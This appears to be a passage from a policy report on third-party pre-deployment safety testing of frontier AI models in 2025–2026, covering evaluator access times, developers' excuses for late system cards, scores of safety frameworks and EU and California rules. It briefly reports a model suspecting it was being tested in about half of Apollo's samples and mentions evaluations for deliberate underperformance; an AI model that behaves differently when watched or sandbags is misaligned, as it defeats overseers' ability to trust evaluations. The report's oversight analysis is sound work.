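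The three companies for which the table lists no outside evaluators may have used some without disclosing it. None of the three had signed the Code, but neither had Z.ai, which did report outside evaluation, so signing can't fully explain the difference. Outsiders can also examine a model with downloadable weights, such as R1, without the developer's help. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Users could learn about risks from its findings, but the findings came too late to affect the release, and downloaded weights can't be recalled.

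### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic kept using outside evaluators for their main releases in 2026, and neither publicly gave a reason for going without them. The table lists only publicly known evaluators, so others may have taken part.

| Release | Outside evaluators and what they examined | Time they had, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | British institute; CAISI; Apollo, which gave no formal assessment | British institute: three working days. CAISI: one week |
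| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio on biology; Irregular, CAISI and the British institute on cyberattacks; Apollo on deliberate underperformance | SecureBio: eight days |
| Claude Opus 5, July | British institute on cyberattacks | Not known |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | METR on automating AI research; others on safeguards | METR: ten business days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | SecureBio on biology; Irregular on cyberattacks; Apollo and the British institute on harmful tendencies; Gray Swan on hidden instructions | SecureBio: four days. Apollo: three days |

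Several of these periods come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which lists only disclosed periods. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. METR's access to GPT-5 began on 10 July 2025, and the model came out on 7 August. If the access lasted until release, it covered exactly the 20 business days that the Code recommends. Every later period on the list is much shorter, although both companies had signed the Code.

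An outside evaluator can take part in testing a model without formally assessing it, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before release, and gave no formal assessment because it expected that building the experiments it needed would take much longer. Anthropic still would not have needed an exemption, because it had also brought in two government testers. Anthropic was also late with its own separate report on the risk of sabotage, which came out on 10 February, five days after the model, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6.

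Outsiders had time to test GPT-5.5's safeguards, but not the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the safeguards to address a problem, and that the British institute could not verify that the final configuration worked. OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that it did, but the public had only the company's word for the version it released.

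GPT-6 Astra was a much bigger step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 86 of 226 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. The British institute had written that a jump in ability calls for more testing, but Apollo had three days with Astra and high-volume access to its visible reasoning on only two of them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo warns that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The time was short, and in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed that it suspected a test. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this warning, since readers could otherwise have taken the low rates as good news.

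METR had longer with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and Anthropic called this consistent with its own judgement that the risk was low. But METR had noted that it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR gave a second opinion on the model's capabilities, and Anthropic alone decided which of its risk levels they corresponded to.

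### The reasons developers have given in public

Most of developers' public excuses are for missing or late safety reports, because outsiders notice a missing report immediately. A developer can use outside evaluators without publishing a report, and vice versa, but without a report the public usually can't tell whether outsiders tested the model.

| Reason | Release | What was missing or late | Would it fit an EU exemption? |
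|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a frontier model" | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | A system card | Only with evidence that the model was similarly safe |
| "Experimental" release | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card, about three weeks late | No |
| Same model with more computing power | GPT-5's "pro" setting, August 2025 | Separate safety tests | Possibly, for each risk that the extra power did not raise |
| Too little time to build the tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo's formal assessment | No, unless an early search for evaluators had failed |
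| None | Grok 4, July 2025 | Model card, about six weeks late | No |

OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. OpenAI decided for itself what counted as the frontier, though skipping full reports on minor models does leave a company more time for the dangerous ones. After criticism, OpenAI opened a public page of safety test results in May 2025 that included GPT-4.1. The results came from OpenAI's own tests, so the criticism led to more disclosure but not to an outside evaluation.

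Google's excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that the model was experimental, was weaker, because the label did not make the model less dangerous and the public could already use it. Google published a short model card in April 2025, which critics found thin, and later a technical report with a section on outside testing. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge it had made at the AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google had not named any outside evaluators for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when it announced Gemini 3 that November, it named some, including Apollo and the British institute.

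xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft safety framework had promised to share evaluation results. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, and it published a card in August. By then xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, so the criticism may not have been the only reason.

OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on GPT-5's "pro" setting, and its reason is the most technical of the five. The setting runs the same model several times in parallel, and the company judged that results for the ordinary version were good enough proxies. That is probably true for questions the model always refuses, but less so for tasks it sometimes completes, since repeated attempts raise the chance of success. OpenAI used related language in September 2026, when an appendix to Astra's system card described "dots", its always-on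 agents, as built on existing model and agent capabilities. That doesn't show that dots had less outside testing, but an agent that runs continuously has more chances to do harm than a model that runs only when prompted, even if the two have the same weights.

### What twelve companies promised

California and Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so what developers promise there about outside evaluation matters as much as what they do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that all twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025 included some form of accountability. METR counted a stated intention to set up oversight inside or outside the company, which is an easy standard to meet.

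In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, Campos's organisation, measured how strong the promises were. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the first score on most criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a loose one ("we may consider").

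Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that SaferAI's founder helped to write, but the 54% is harder to dismiss as unrealistic because it is based on promises that AI companies have already made.

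The companies' promises about outside evaluation were particularly weak. None scored above 25% on letting third parties vet its evaluation methods. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on letting third parties repeat their evaluations, and both could still decide whether to allow this. All twelve companies scored zero on promising that outside evaluators could report independently and without suppression. OpenAI promised to have outsiders evaluate its safeguards if it thought this necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". That resembles the EU's exemption for developers that search for an outside evaluator and fail to find one, except that OpenAI does not have to search or show anyone the result.

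Scores for external audits were higher. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. The authors disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write that framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising outside reviews about once a year, but those covered only whether staff followed the procedures. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.

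The study measures published promises, and a company's practice can be better or worse. Meta's framework came fourth, but the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside evaluators for Llama 4. Z.ai reported some outside testing but had not published a framework, despite having committed to do so. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, the scores also don't measure the quality of a promised audit, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a weak auditor.

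### How the promises changed

Two of the twelve companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them, and both weakened some promises without a clear justification. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, released in August, xAI said only that it "may also provide" outside testers or government agencies with unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also dropped specific limits on dangerous abilities. The researchers cite evidence that Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattacks.

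Google DeepMind's changes mostly concerned its internal procedures. It replaced the names of the three councils that oversaw safety decisions with "appropriate governance function", and it allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. A company may have good reasons to loosen a promise, such as finding the original unworkable, but outsiders can't judge those reasons if the company publishes only the new text.

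Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the other two revisions because Anthropic published extensive reasoning for it. Publishing the reasoning let critics dispute the decision but did not prevent it.

The new policy went further than the old one on outside scrutiny in one respect, by requiring external review of Anthropic's regular risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers see the reports with few or no redactions and assess the company's reasoning as well as its procedures. Anthropic said at the time that its current models did not yet require such a review, so it did not initially have to get one. By October 2026, its arrangement with METR went well beyond what the policy required.

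### Has anyone used the EU exemptions?

As of early December 2026, no signatory is publicly known to have relied on either exemption, and no justification has been published. This is weak evidence that none has done so, because a company has to give its justification only to the AI Office.

Anthropic's release dates give reason to suspect that it has used the similarity exemption. It released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May 2026, Sonnet 5 at the end of June, Opus 5 in late July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. These releases were three to six weeks apart, which is too short for a four-week public call followed by a four-week evaluation. The company must have had evaluators ready in advance, used shorter evaluations or relied on an exemption for some risks.

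Anthropic's system cards also compare its models with one another, as a claim of similarity would require. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 makes a similar statement. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5. These statements do not show that outsiders tested these models less. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that the British institute tested Opus 5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and found it modestly worse than Mythos 5's.

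The Code compares models risk by risk, so an overall comparison would not be enough for the exemption. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk, but more than earlier Sonnet models did. Comparing it with the previous Sonnet would therefore count against an exemption for loss of control, while comparing it with one of Anthropic's larger models might support one. Only the AI Office could see which comparison a company had used.

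A failed search would be easier for outsiders to notice, since they can see a public call for evaluators. But a company can also search by writing privately to evaluators it knows, and those who turn down an unreasonable offer may stay quiet to protect their chances of getting another offer.

### Complaints under California's law

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

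The dispute was about safeguards, and a similar complaint about outside evaluation would seem hard to bring. SB 53 requires only disclosure, so such a complaint would need a hidden omission or a broken promise. Most frameworks promise outside testing only when the company considers it appropriate. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A lack of complaints about missing evaluators would therefore show very little about whether developers use them.

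No public penalty under SB 53 is known, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack is still undecided.

### What best explains the changes

Developers used outside evaluators before anyone required them to. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, so neither the EU Code nor the American laws can explain why the practice began. They might explain why it spread, why companies disclosed more and why a few evaluators got deeper access in 2026, but these changes probably have different causes.

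Public criticism is the most plausible explanation for the disclosures of 2025. Google and xAI published missing reports within weeks of being criticised, and Google later named evaluators it had kept anonymous. But Google might have published its report anyway once the model was no longer experimental, and OpenAI did not publish a report for GPT-4.1 despite criticism. Criticism also works best when an omission is easy to notice. Far fewer people complained that Apollo had three days to test Astra than probably would have if Astra had been released without a system card.

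Incidents are the explanation that best fits the timing of the deeper access in late 2026. Companies pledged employee-like access in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low in August, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. However, Congress already had a bill on compulsory assessment before it, and METR had worked inside Anthropic in March, before these events. The incident may have sped up a change already under way, and the companies may have been trying to shape a law they expected.

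The law has most clearly affected company procedures. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, to show how it meets that act and the EU Code. By September 2026 it was engaging outside evaluators under the framework and using their input to decide whether to launch a model. Because the procedure is written down, it is harder to drop quietly than an informal practice would be. The EU also recommends giving evaluators 20 business days, but this has had no visible effect on how long they get. Astra came out a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and two of Astra's evaluators had four days or less.

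There is almost no evidence on whether the duty to explain has changed anything. Outsiders would see the same thing whether it worked perfectly, with developers who lacked a good excuse hiring evaluators instead of writing justifications, or failed completely, with developers sending the AI Office poor justifications that nobody rejected. The AI Office could show which is happening by publishing how many exemptions companies claimed each year, for which risks, and how many it questioned, without naming anyone.

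Even the better-supported explanations rest on evidence from a handful of companies that faced criticism, incidents and new laws at nearly the same time. Meta is the closest to a comparison case because it never signed the Code. It disclosed no outside evaluators for Llama 4 in 2025 but took part in METR's study of internal models in 2026, which suggests that something other than the Code was pushing developers towards outside scrutiny. But Meta still had to satisfy the AI Act and California's law, so even this case doesn't separate the effect of legal pressure from that of criticism and incidents.
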